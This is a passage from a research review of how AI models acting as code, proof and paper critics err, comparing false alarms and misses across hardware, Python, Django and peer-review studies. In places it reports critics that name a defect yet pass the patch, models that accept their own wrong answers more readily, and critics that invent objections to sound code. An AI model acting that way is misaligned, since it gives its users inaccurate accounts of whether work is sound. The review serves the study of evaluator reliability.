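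The ratio of false alarms to misses depends heavily on which modules are labeled buggy. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and dropped six after seeing the models' answers, because the "buggy" module in each worked correctly and had failed its test only through a quirk of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the misses. False alarms outnumber misses by 2.8 to 1 with the six included and by 5.5 to 1 without them. Dropping them was reasonable, because a critic is right to accept a working module. Zhu and Ranawat (2026), in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, had already warned that scores on RTL code can depend on how a test treats resets and the first clock cycle. Most of the real bugs in RTLReviewBench come from their collection.

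The results apply to self-contained modules of at most 134 lines. Most of the modules come from a public set of exercises whose solutions may be in the models' training data.

### Asking for an explanation

In March 2026 Jin and Chen tested five models on their matched Python programs, more than 1,400 in all, with three prompts. The first asked only whether the program met its requirement. The second also asked for a brief explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. These are the results of the first two prompts on MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises.

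| Model | Miss rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with explanation | False alarm rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 0.4% | 74.7% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3% | 11.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 58.5% | 55.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 5.3% | 7.1% | 60.9% | 47.8% |

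When GPT-4o had to explain its verdicts, it caught all 19 buggy programs it had previously missed, but it also raised about 200 more false alarms. It seems to have lowered its threshold for calling a program buggy. With the usual correction for a 100% hit rate, c, which measures that threshold, fell from about −0.7 to −1.9, while d', which measures how well the model tells buggy programs from correct ones, rose from 2.1 to 2.4. If the model had missed one buggy program, d' would not have risen.

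Only GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter. Gemini barely changed, Claude became slightly more lenient on this benchmark and stricter on another, and Mistral became clearly more lenient. Asking for a corrected program had a more consistent effect. On MBPP, it gave every model a higher false alarm rate than asking only for a verdict did, and GPT-4o's rate rose to 87.9%.

Most of these models were already out of date when the study appeared. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which shifted most, date from 2024. The false alarm rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the study is still useful for showing what false alarms contain and what effect a prompt has.

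### What do strict critics object to?

Jin and Chen sorted the stated reasons for 4,190 false alarms into categories. The largest, at 48.2%, was "logic error", which covers claims that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Claims without such an example are hard to refute. A programmer can check a claim that a program crashes on an empty list by running it on one, but if the claim is only that the logic is incorrect, the programmer has to work through the whole program to refute it.

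Another 14.1% of the false alarms rested on requirements the critic had invented, 13.2% on mistaken claims about boundaries (for example, that a "less than" should be "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The critics mostly made the more serious claim that working programs would fail. Jin and Chen suggest that models may take the frequency of boundary mistakes in real code as proof that a particular program contains one.

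The hardware critics made similar errors. Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false alarms, 27 were about details such as the bit width of a number or the encoding of a circuit's states, and 22 were about timing or reset conventions, often ones missing from the specification. Nine more came from errors such as rejecting legal SystemVerilog because older Verilog doesn't allow it. In the last three, the model contradicted its own verdict.

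A critic can raise a false alarm by misapplying a rule of the programming language. In one case, a correct Verilog module shifted a four-bit number to the left and stored the result in an eight-bit space. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged the shift, with 98% confidence, as cutting off the top bits. In this context, Verilog computes the shift using the destination's eight bits rather than four, so nothing is lost.

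AI critics reject sound mathematical proofs for similar reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that write and check proofs, divides these wrongful rejections into two types. In one, the critic penalises a proof for leaving out routine steps or for a harmless flaw in presentation. In the other, it rejects a proof for using a different but equivalent formulation. For example, one critic rejected a proof for building a standard family of sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same family.

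It is sometimes unclear whether such an objection is a false alarm. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that caught all 10 invalid proofs in a small test and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. It rejected one proof for dividing by certain diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allowed to be zero. The human expert had assumed the entries were positive, as people in the field usually do. Like the AI reviewer that faulted a particle physics paper for following its field's norms, the checker applied the written standard instead of the specialists' unwritten one. The ordinary AI checkers in the same test were pedantic about valid proofs but also repeatedly accepted invalid ones, so pedantry does not guarantee a low miss rate.

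### Verdict first or reasoning first?

Each token a language model writes can depend only on what comes before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't affect that verdict. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict first, and in 15 answers the model then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, accepted a module, worked out in its explanation that the module computed the wrong logical function, and ended by calling it buggy. When the reason came first, all 15 verdicts were right.

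Reason-first prompting required the model to give its reason before its verdict and to trace signals and timing through the module step by step. To separate the effects of these two changes, Mahmud tried all four combinations on the three models that had gained most from both together.

| | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
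| **False alarm rate** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.4% | 33.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 58.8% | 23.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 27.2% | 15.8% |
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Tracing after the verdict tripled answer length and lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Putting the reason first, without tracing, raised accuracy by 8 points, and making both changes raised it by 13.

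For the two GPT models, part of this gain came from trading one type of error for the other. When the reason came first, GPT-4.1 mini's d' stayed at just over 1.8 while its c moved from −1.0 to −0.2, and GPT-4.1's d' fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7. Only Gemma 4 became better at telling flawed modules from sound ones, with d' rising from 2.1 to 2.5. Adding tracing then raised d' for all three models, to 2.2 for GPT-4.1, 2.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 for Gemma 4. Each value rests on 2 to 16 misses, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the results suggest that field order mainly moved the GPT models' thresholds.

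Reducing false alarms can still be worth missing more bugs. With both changes, GPT-4.1 mini raised 40 fewer false alarms and missed 13 more bugs. If only 100 of 1,000 modules were flawed, the same rates would mean about 316 fewer false alarms and 11 more missed bugs. An engineer who has to investigate every rejection would probably accept that, but a company about to manufacture the chip might not.

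The other nine models gained less than 5 points of accuracy or none, so the averages for the chosen three overstate the usual benefit. Many of the nine already reasoned at length before answering. Llama 3.3's false alarm rate fell from 41% to 29%, but its miss rate rose from 26% to 36%.

Asking the same model several times did not help. Mahmud sampled five answers per module from each of three models, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five answers agreed on 93–94% of the modules, including most of those the model got wrong. These errors were systematic, so voting did not remove them. A panel of different models did better. Users also can't easily filter out the false alarms by confidence, because the terse models' stated confidence was near certainty even though between a sixth and a third of their verdicts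 were wrong. Gemma 4's stated confidence was 100% on 224 of 228 modules.

Some of the terse models could tell correct modules from faulty ones better than they did in their separate verdicts. GPT-4.1 judged both modules of a pair correctly only 40% of the time when it saw them separately. When it was shown both together and asked which one met the specification, it chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 62% of pairs. This improvement suggests that a badly placed threshold caused many of the errors on separate modules, since a side-by-side choice depends little on a threshold. Even side by side, GPT-4.1 rejected both modules in 40 of the 228 comparisons.

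### Why did explanations make GPT-4o stricter?

Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o rejected more sound programs when asked for explanations. This does not contradict the benefit of reasoning before a verdict, because both of their explanation prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o wrote its explanations too late to use them. The longer prompt told the model to answer only yes or no, and then to explain and repair the program if the answer was no.

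The models gave their verdicts before their explanations, so the explanations couldn't improve the verdicts, but this order doesn't explain why the verdicts got worse. A model reads the whole prompt before answering, so the request for an explanation must itself have affected the verdict. A prompt that requires further work only after a no may suggest that the program is faulty. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their prompts may have changed the standard the models applied. The effect varies. In the hardware test, a request for tracing after the verdict raised GPT-4.1's false alarm rate by only 3 points and lowered Gemma 4's by 4.

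An earlier experiment supports this account. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) also tested two prompts that put the analysis first. One had the model list the program's obligations and check each in turn. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. GPT-4o's false alarm rates were as follows.

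| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 47.6% | 36.3% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 78.0% | 61.8% |
| List of obligations, then verdict | 28.0% | 51.7% |
| Comparison of behaviour, then verdict | 14.6% | 31.1% |

On HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, the same model was much stricter when it gave its verdict before explaining it, and much less strict when it analyzed the program first. On MBPP, only the comparison prompt did better than the plain verdict. The new prompts also dropped the request for a repair, so the order was not the only difference. More importantly, Jin and Chen's 2025 experiment included only sound programs, so we can't tell from it how many bugs the more accepting critics would have missed.

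Outside code, the effect can be reversed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two small models grade open-ended answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. The graders were stricter when they wrote a critique before the verdict than when they gave the verdict first. Giving the verdict first was also the most accurate format in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three larger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken critique can mislead a weak grader.

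The difference may come from the type of reasoning. Tracing a program can confirm that it works, whereas a critique of a medical answer will probably list shortcomings and so tend to lead to a negative verdict. Neither study tests this idea. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that reversing the order of reasoning and verdict changed the accuracy of three models by 3 points or less, with no consistent direction. Putting the reasoning first is therefore a well-supported way to reduce false alarms when terse models judge code, but it is not a general remedy for strictness.

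### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some of a strict critic's hits may rest on imaginary flaws, which would lead an engineer to look for the defect in the wrong place. To measure how often this happened, Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 hits on the hardware test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each explanation named the real defect. Mahmud gave them both modules and the failed simulation, but not the name of the model that had written the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models had marked false.

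The explanations named the real defect in 94% of hits. Another 50 explanations contained false claims, and the person confirmed 48 of these as false. Most of the rest were vague. The share of buggy modules that a critic both rejected and explained correctly is a stricter measure than its hit rate.

| Model | Hit rate | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 99.1% |
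| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 seems to catch more bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 when only verdicts are scored, but it catches fewer when rejections for the wrong reason count as misses. In one module, a reset took effect immediately when it should have waited for the next clock tick. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all overlooked this bug. The two GPT models rejected the module anyway, over a construct that is legal in SystemVerilog, so scoring by verdict credited them with a catch. Gemini correctly recognised the construct as legal and accepted the module, which gave it its only miss in the test.

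GPT-4.1 identified the real defect in nine out of ten buggy modules, even though it also rejected 59% of the sound ones. It may look for something to object to in every module, reporting the real bug if there is one and something harmless otherwise. If so, its accuracy on buggy modules would be a poor guide to how far an engineer should trust its findings in general.

Both AI judges in the audit judged explanations from their own developer's models more favorably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by up to 9 points. Using judges from different companies and a human check reduces this bias.

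Jin and Chen ran a similar check with GPT-4o as the judge. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom at least 91% of the time but the recorded type of bug only 38–75% of the time. Matching the symptom is easy, since "incorrect output" describes most bugs. The figure for bug type probably understates how often the models understood the bug. In one mismatch, a loop stopped when a number reached 12 instead of 0. The critic identified that condition and explained what it should be, which was enough for a programmer to fix the bug, but it described the problem as missing logic, while the bug was labelled as a wrong value.

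### Why artificial bugs make critics look safer

Researchers often make test sets by inserting small errors into sound programs, such as swapping one operator for another. Mahmud had both an inserted bug and a real one for 42 of the hardware designs. Together, the twelve critic models missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). They rejected the sound versions of these designs about equally often in both tests.

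Mahmud suggests that an inserted error changes one visible token, while a bug written by a language model sits in code designed to look right. All twelve models judged the same 42 designs, so the 504 judgments are weaker evidence than 504 independent ones would be. Still, the difference was in the same direction for ten of the twelve models.

The gap may be much wider in ordinary software. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on code review. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.847 on inserted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The inserted bugs were familiar types that typically affected about five lines, with one bug per change. Both misses and false alarms lower F1, so the scores don't show how much of the difference came from misses.

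Inserted bugs therefore lower a critic's measured miss rate without changing its false alarm rate, which makes the critic look stricter than it is. Jin and Chen used inserted bugs for most of their buggy programs, so the near-zero miss rates in their study are probably too low. The hardware critics were still strict on the 42 designs with real bugs, where they rejected 22% of the sound modules and missed 5.6% of the flawed ones.

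## When do AI critics accept flawed work?

The hardware and Python critics described above missed few bugs but often rejected working code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the opposite in three Anthropic models, one of which was also among the hardware critics. In November, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches (proposed code changes) to Django, a Python framework for building websites. AI agents had written the patches to fix problems users had reported.

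All 90 patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents. The researchers then used a stronger set of tests, SWE-ABS, and a list of written rules to label 55 patches wrong and 35 correct. The critics could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but they could not access the internet or see the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

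| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) |
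| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

The models were lenient at every effort setting. More effort reduced misses in all three, though the evidence is weaker for Sonnet. False alarms barely changed for Opus and Sonnet. Part of the problem at low effort was that Opus skipped its thinking step in 18 of 90 reviews. It accepted the patch in all 18, and 6 of those patches were wrong.

Haiku was the exception on false alarms. Between low and medium effort, it rejected 8 more wrong patches but also 5 more correct ones, and its d', which measures how well it tells the two apart, fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. The researchers counted three unusable replies at medium effort as rejections. At high effort, it rejected 7 more wrong patches and 3 fewer correct ones than at medium effort, and its d' rose to 1.2.

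Shen and colleagues count about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests as wrong. At that rate, 83% of these patches are correct before review. Of those that Opus accepts at high effort, 91% would be correct, leaving about one in eleven wrong.

### Were the accepted patches really wrong?

SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fixes, so a test can check for behaviour that the user never asked for in the report. For each wrong patch, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the report required the behaviour that the failing test checks.

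| Does the report require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 |
| No test fails (wrong on other evidence) | 3 | 0 |

Some of the 17 acceptances in the third row may therefore be right. Without those 32 patches, Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. That is still about six times its false alarm rate, so Opus remains lenient, though less so. The benefit of extra effort, however, is no longer statistically clear for any of the models. The split is uncertain because Opus alone made it, after the results were known, and Opus was also one of the critics. If Opus reads users' reports too narrowly, it would wrongly accept a patch as a reviewer and then excuse the same patch when classifying it.

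The false alarms are ambiguous too. Across the nine settings, the critics rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 cases the complaint described a real defect that the official fix also has, and in 5 a real defect outside the scope of the report. Only one complaint described a defect that does not occur. These critics mostly differed from the label on how much a patch had to fix, whereas the hardware critics often misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented requirements.

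### Describing a defect and passing the patch

In many of the misses, the critic noticed the flaw and accepted the patch anyway. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 163 named a specific concern about how the code would behave, and 111 named the defect that made the patch wrong. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and described the defect in 16 of them.

The critics were better at finding defects than at rejecting the patches that contained them. When reviewing wrong patches, they named the defect in 52% of reviews but rejected the patch in 41%, so some reviews named the defect and still accepted the patch. An engineer who sees only "pass" or "fail" misses much of what the critics found.

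The prompt probably contributed to critics accepting flawed patches. Its instructions were to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and to report anything else as feedback. A critic could have noticed a defect, decided the user's report did not cover it, and passed the patch as instructed. It could also have misjudged a defect that mattered. Shen and colleagues did not determine which happened more often.

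AI peer reviewers, too, can criticize papers well but tend to score them generously. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated referee's on 48.6% of papers, and the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more significant on average than that referee's. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human scores for papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A GPT-based reviewer gave an average score of 7.3, a Claude-based reviewer gave 6.1, and human reviewers gave 4.3.

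The AI scores were generous, and they also ranked papers less well than human scores did. An editor could correct for the generosity by raising the score needed for acceptance, but that would not fix the ranking. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours people, because only about a fifth of the conference's reviews were AI-generated, so the human average for a paper usually drew on more reviews and was less noisy.

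### Models that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) coined the term "agreeableness bias" for critics that reliably recognise good work but rarely recognise bad work. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because the advice was wrong or referred to code the student had not written.

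Most of the fourteen critics accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its sensitivity (d') is about 1.1, the same as for a critic that rejects 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback. Gemini therefore objected more readily than the other critics but was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

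The prompt may have made the critics more likely to accept the feedback. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, and the first item in its worked example was valid. It also required an analysis before the verdict, the order that made some hardware critics less strict. Jain and colleagues did not test these features separately.

Taking a majority vote of the fourteen critics made little difference because they shared so many misses, and it rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four critics object, raised that only to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback.

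The other remedy, based on regression, leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the score that a model earns from them. It rests on the equation

P = g × a + (1 − g) × m

where P is the share of a model's feedback that a critic accepts, g is the share that is really valid, a is the critic's acceptance rate for valid feedback and m is its miss rate. Suppose a is 96%, m is 75% and 90% of the feedback is valid. The critic then accepts 93.9% of it, and anyone who knows a and m can work back from 93.9% to 90%. The calculation is delicate, since this critic accepts valid feedback only 21 points more often than invalid feedback. An error of one point in P moves the estimate of g by nearly five.

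Jain and colleagues made the estimate more stable by fitting all fourteen critics at once and using human labels to constrain the fit. When they used labels for five models to predict the sixth, the error was 1.2 points, compared with a maximum error of 2.8 points for the best veto. Without any labels, the error was 15.8 points. A developer can use the method to estimate how often a model's feedback is valid, but it doesn't identify which pieces of feedback a student should ignore.

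Small models can be lenient even when they are given the right answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well sixteen open models with at most 14 billion parameters marked answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions against a reference answer. For the three best critics, 60–65% of errors were misses, meaning that the critic accepted a wrong answer. That share understates their leniency if most of the answers were right, because there were then fewer wrong answers to accept than right ones to reject. For example, if 80% of answers are right and a critic misjudges 10% of all answers, with misses making up 60% of those errors, it accepts 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones.

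Some of these errors may be mistakes in the automatic marking used to score the critics. On one set of multiple-choice questions, several of the strongest critics all reached only 79–80% accuracy despite having the reference answer, which suggests that the marking was sometimes wrong.

### Do models go easier on their own work?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Jin and Chen) studied models that check their own answers. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were wrong. Misses were more frequent than false alarms in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

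The researchers had six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written each one. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each critic was in general and for errors that fooled most critics. The odds ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a critic accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 93%.

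The most likely reason is that the critic misreads the image the same way twice. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time, so hiding the answer is a poor remedy.

Jin and colleagues' own remedy, MirageCheck, replaces the second attempt with a narrower test:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer.
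2. If the two answers differ, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as which lung contains a shadow.
3. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either of the two answers.
4. The model decides which answer the observation supports, and the original acceptance stands only if it supports the original answer.

In an early version, this kind of test withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. It separates wrong answers from right ones, but it also creates new false alarms.

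Most research on "self-preference" tests whether a model favours its own answers when it ranks or grades several, rather than whether it accepts flawed work. A good model's answers may deserve a high rank, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give that answer.

Such controls have weakened many earlier results. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four prominent studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the evaluators' uncertainty. Half of the reported effects lost statistical significance. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested twenty models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. *A Shared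 Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference in its data for a model's own text.

Other results suggest some real leniency. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, analysed 7,489 judgments and found that models were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after adjusting for each critic's strictness and each model's failure rate. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this preference for a model's own family was stronger for outputs that the model recognised as its own.

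The medical result is larger and more uniform, probably because that study looked only at wrong answers. When a gap in a model's knowledge leads to a wrong answer, the same gap keeps the model from detecting the error. This is a good reason to use a different model as the critic, even if self-preference in general turns out to be small.

### Critics that lean in different directions on the same task

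*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt to ask four models whether chatbots' answers respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then compared their verdicts with expert labels. It also tested the models on 711 borderline answers that the experts had labelled "partially aligned", for which neither verdict is correct.

| Critic | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Borderline answers called violations |
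|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2% | 11.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0% | 8.6% | 55.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.9% | 6.8% | 47.1% |
| Fanar | 74.3% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

GPT-4o-mini raised false alarms and missed violations at similar rates, and the other three models were lenient. Raad and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini as clearly on the strict side because it made 252 false alarms and 112 misses, but the test contained twice as many acceptable answers as violations, so the model had twice as many chances to raise a false alarm. Fanar, a Qatari model, was extremely lenient. Its safety filter blocked many of the violations from being judged, so its rates cover only the cases the filter let through.

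Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Fanar's hit rate from 26% to 45% and its false alarm rate from 0.9% to 2.7%. Its ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones (d') hardly changed, from 1.7 to 1.8, so the examples mainly lowered its threshold for flagging an answer. The four models kept the same order from strictest to most lenient on the borderline answers.

### What decides which way a critic errs?

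Whether an AI critic is more likely to accept flawed work or reject sound work depends on its threshold for flagging a flaw and on how hard the flaws are to see. The studies differ in both, so some can find strict critics while others find lenient ones.

| Critic | Work | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Hardware modules | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Hardware modules | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | +0.1 |
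| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | Django patches | 49.1% | 11.4% | 1.2 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Django patches | 54.5% | 5.7% | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| Typical critic in *Beyond Consensus* | Feedback to students | 25% | 4% | 1.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Human rights answers | 89.8% | 11.2% | 2.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 on hardware and Opus on Django have nearly the same d', so each told flawed work from sound work about equally well on its own task. Their thresholds for flagging work as flawed are almost two standard deviations apart. Because the tasks differ, the similar d' values don't show that the two models are equally able. The figures for Opus are also rough, since one more false alarm among the 35 correct patches would lower its d' to 1.5.

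Haiku appears in both studies, and its change of direction has a different explanation. The formulas for d' and c combine into

c = −z(false alarm rate) − d'/2

The first term is the distance of the threshold above the average sound item. If that distance stays fixed and the flaws become harder to see, d' falls and c rises, so a critic can become lenient without changing its standard for sound work. Haiku's distance was 2.1 on hardware and 1.2 on Django, so it rejected sound work more readily on Django. It still counts as lenient on Django, and close to balanced on hardware, because it was much worse at telling wrong patches from sound ones.

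AI critics accept flawed work partly because its flaws are plausible. The Django patches had all passed a set of tests, which removed the more obvious failures. The buggy hardware modules in Mahmud's study had failed their tests, but the critics still missed real bugs more often than artificial ones. Doubtful labels would have the same effect, because a critic cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that is wrong only according to its label.

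More effort mainly improved Opus's ability to tell flawed work from sound work. Between low and high effort, its d' (a measure of that ability) rose from 1.1 to 1.7, and its c (a measure of leniency) fell from 1.0 to 0.7. Its false alarm rate stayed the same, so c fell entirely because Opus detected more of the flaws. Opus became less lenient with more effort but was not strict at any effort level.

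**Instructions** are the cause of threshold changes with the best experimental support, because researchers can alter them while keeping everything else fixed. Jin and Chen made some critics stricter by asking for explanations and repairs. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models score 120 ICLR 2026 papers with a standard prompt and a strict one.

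| AI reviewer | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

With the standard prompt, all five AI reviewers scored the papers 0.42 to 2.93 points higher than human reviewers had. With the strict prompt, three of the five scored them lower, so the prompt partly explains the inflated scores in AI peer review.

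How much an instruction changes a critic's accuracy depends on the model. When Laddha and colleagues told their critics to be lenient, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 10 points as it began to accept wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A strict instruction lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 12 points because it began to reject right answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than a tenth of a point across six such instructions when it gave quick verdicts.

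**The model** also affects whether a critic leans toward accepting or rejecting work, even when the instructions are the same, as the human rights critics show. Developers can't assume that a prompt will produce the same lean after they switch models.

**Tools** probably make critics less likely to report faults that don't exist. In 216 of the 232 rejections on Django, the critic showed an input that produced the fault or a command it had run, while Mahmud's critics could only read the code. However, neither study tested the same critic with and without tools. Critics can also be lenient without tools, as the medical critics were.

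Critics are more lenient when they share the author's blind spots, but this does not explain the contrast between hardware and Django. Most of the hardware bugs came from Qwen models, none of which served as a critic, and the Django patches came from many different agents. Opus could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, and it may have accepted wrong patches because they resembled the fix it remembered. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it recalled completely, against 31% where it recalled only part. The problems with completely recalled fixes may also have been harder to review.

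## What happens when AI critics review code in real projects?

In a working software project, nobody has a complete list of the bugs, and every false alarm takes up an engineer's time. The best-documented case is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Its developers review code on public mailing lists, where in 2026 they argued about an AI critic called Sashiko.

### Sashiko and the 1,000 missed bugs

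Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced the tool, Sashiko, in March. It reads every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review each patch in several stages, each from a different angle. Its instructions grew out of prompts by Chris Mason, another kernel developer.

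Kernel developers who fix a bug usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that caused it. Gushchin used these tags to collect 1,000 recent bugs, without filtering them. Sashiko found 53%, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. No reviewer could reach 100%, because some of the bugs, such as awkward build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

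Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, but the way Gushchin collected the bugs guaranteed that result. If a reviewer catches a bug before the patch goes in, nobody has to repair it later, so it never gets a tag. Sashiko's documentation nevertheless relies on this result when it describes the tool as in some sense "already above the human level".

Suppose patches arrive with 1,000 bugs and people catch 800 of them. Suppose also that Sashiko would catch 400 of those 800, and 106 of the 200 that people miss. On the 200 missed bugs, Sashiko scores 53% and people score 0%, but on all 1,000, Sashiko scores 51% and people score 80%. A sample of bugs that Sashiko had missed would favour people in the same way. CriticGPT's natural bugs had all been caught by a person, so that sample was biased towards people, while Gushchin's was biased towards the AI.

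The 53% is more useful for estimating how much an AI critic could add to existing review. If people had read and acted on its findings, about half of these bugs might never have reached users.

The test can't measure false alarms on sound work, because every change in it contained a bug. To measure them, Gushchin asked for a vetted collection of "officially perfect commits". Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel's memory-management code, doubted that the kernel had any, including his own. Gushchin instead checked a limited number of reviews by hand. According to Sashiko's documentation, the false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", and most of the false alarms fall in a grey zone. The 20% is presumably the share of findings that are wrong, which would mean a precision of at least 80%.

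### Half noise, half signal

Stoakes gave a much lower figure. In his first reply to the announcement, Stoakes (2026) called Sashiko useful but noisier than Mason's prompts run through Claude. Later that day, he rated its output on one of his own patch series as "maybe 50/50 noise/signal". He still thought it was worth having because it had led him to fix several real bugs in that series.

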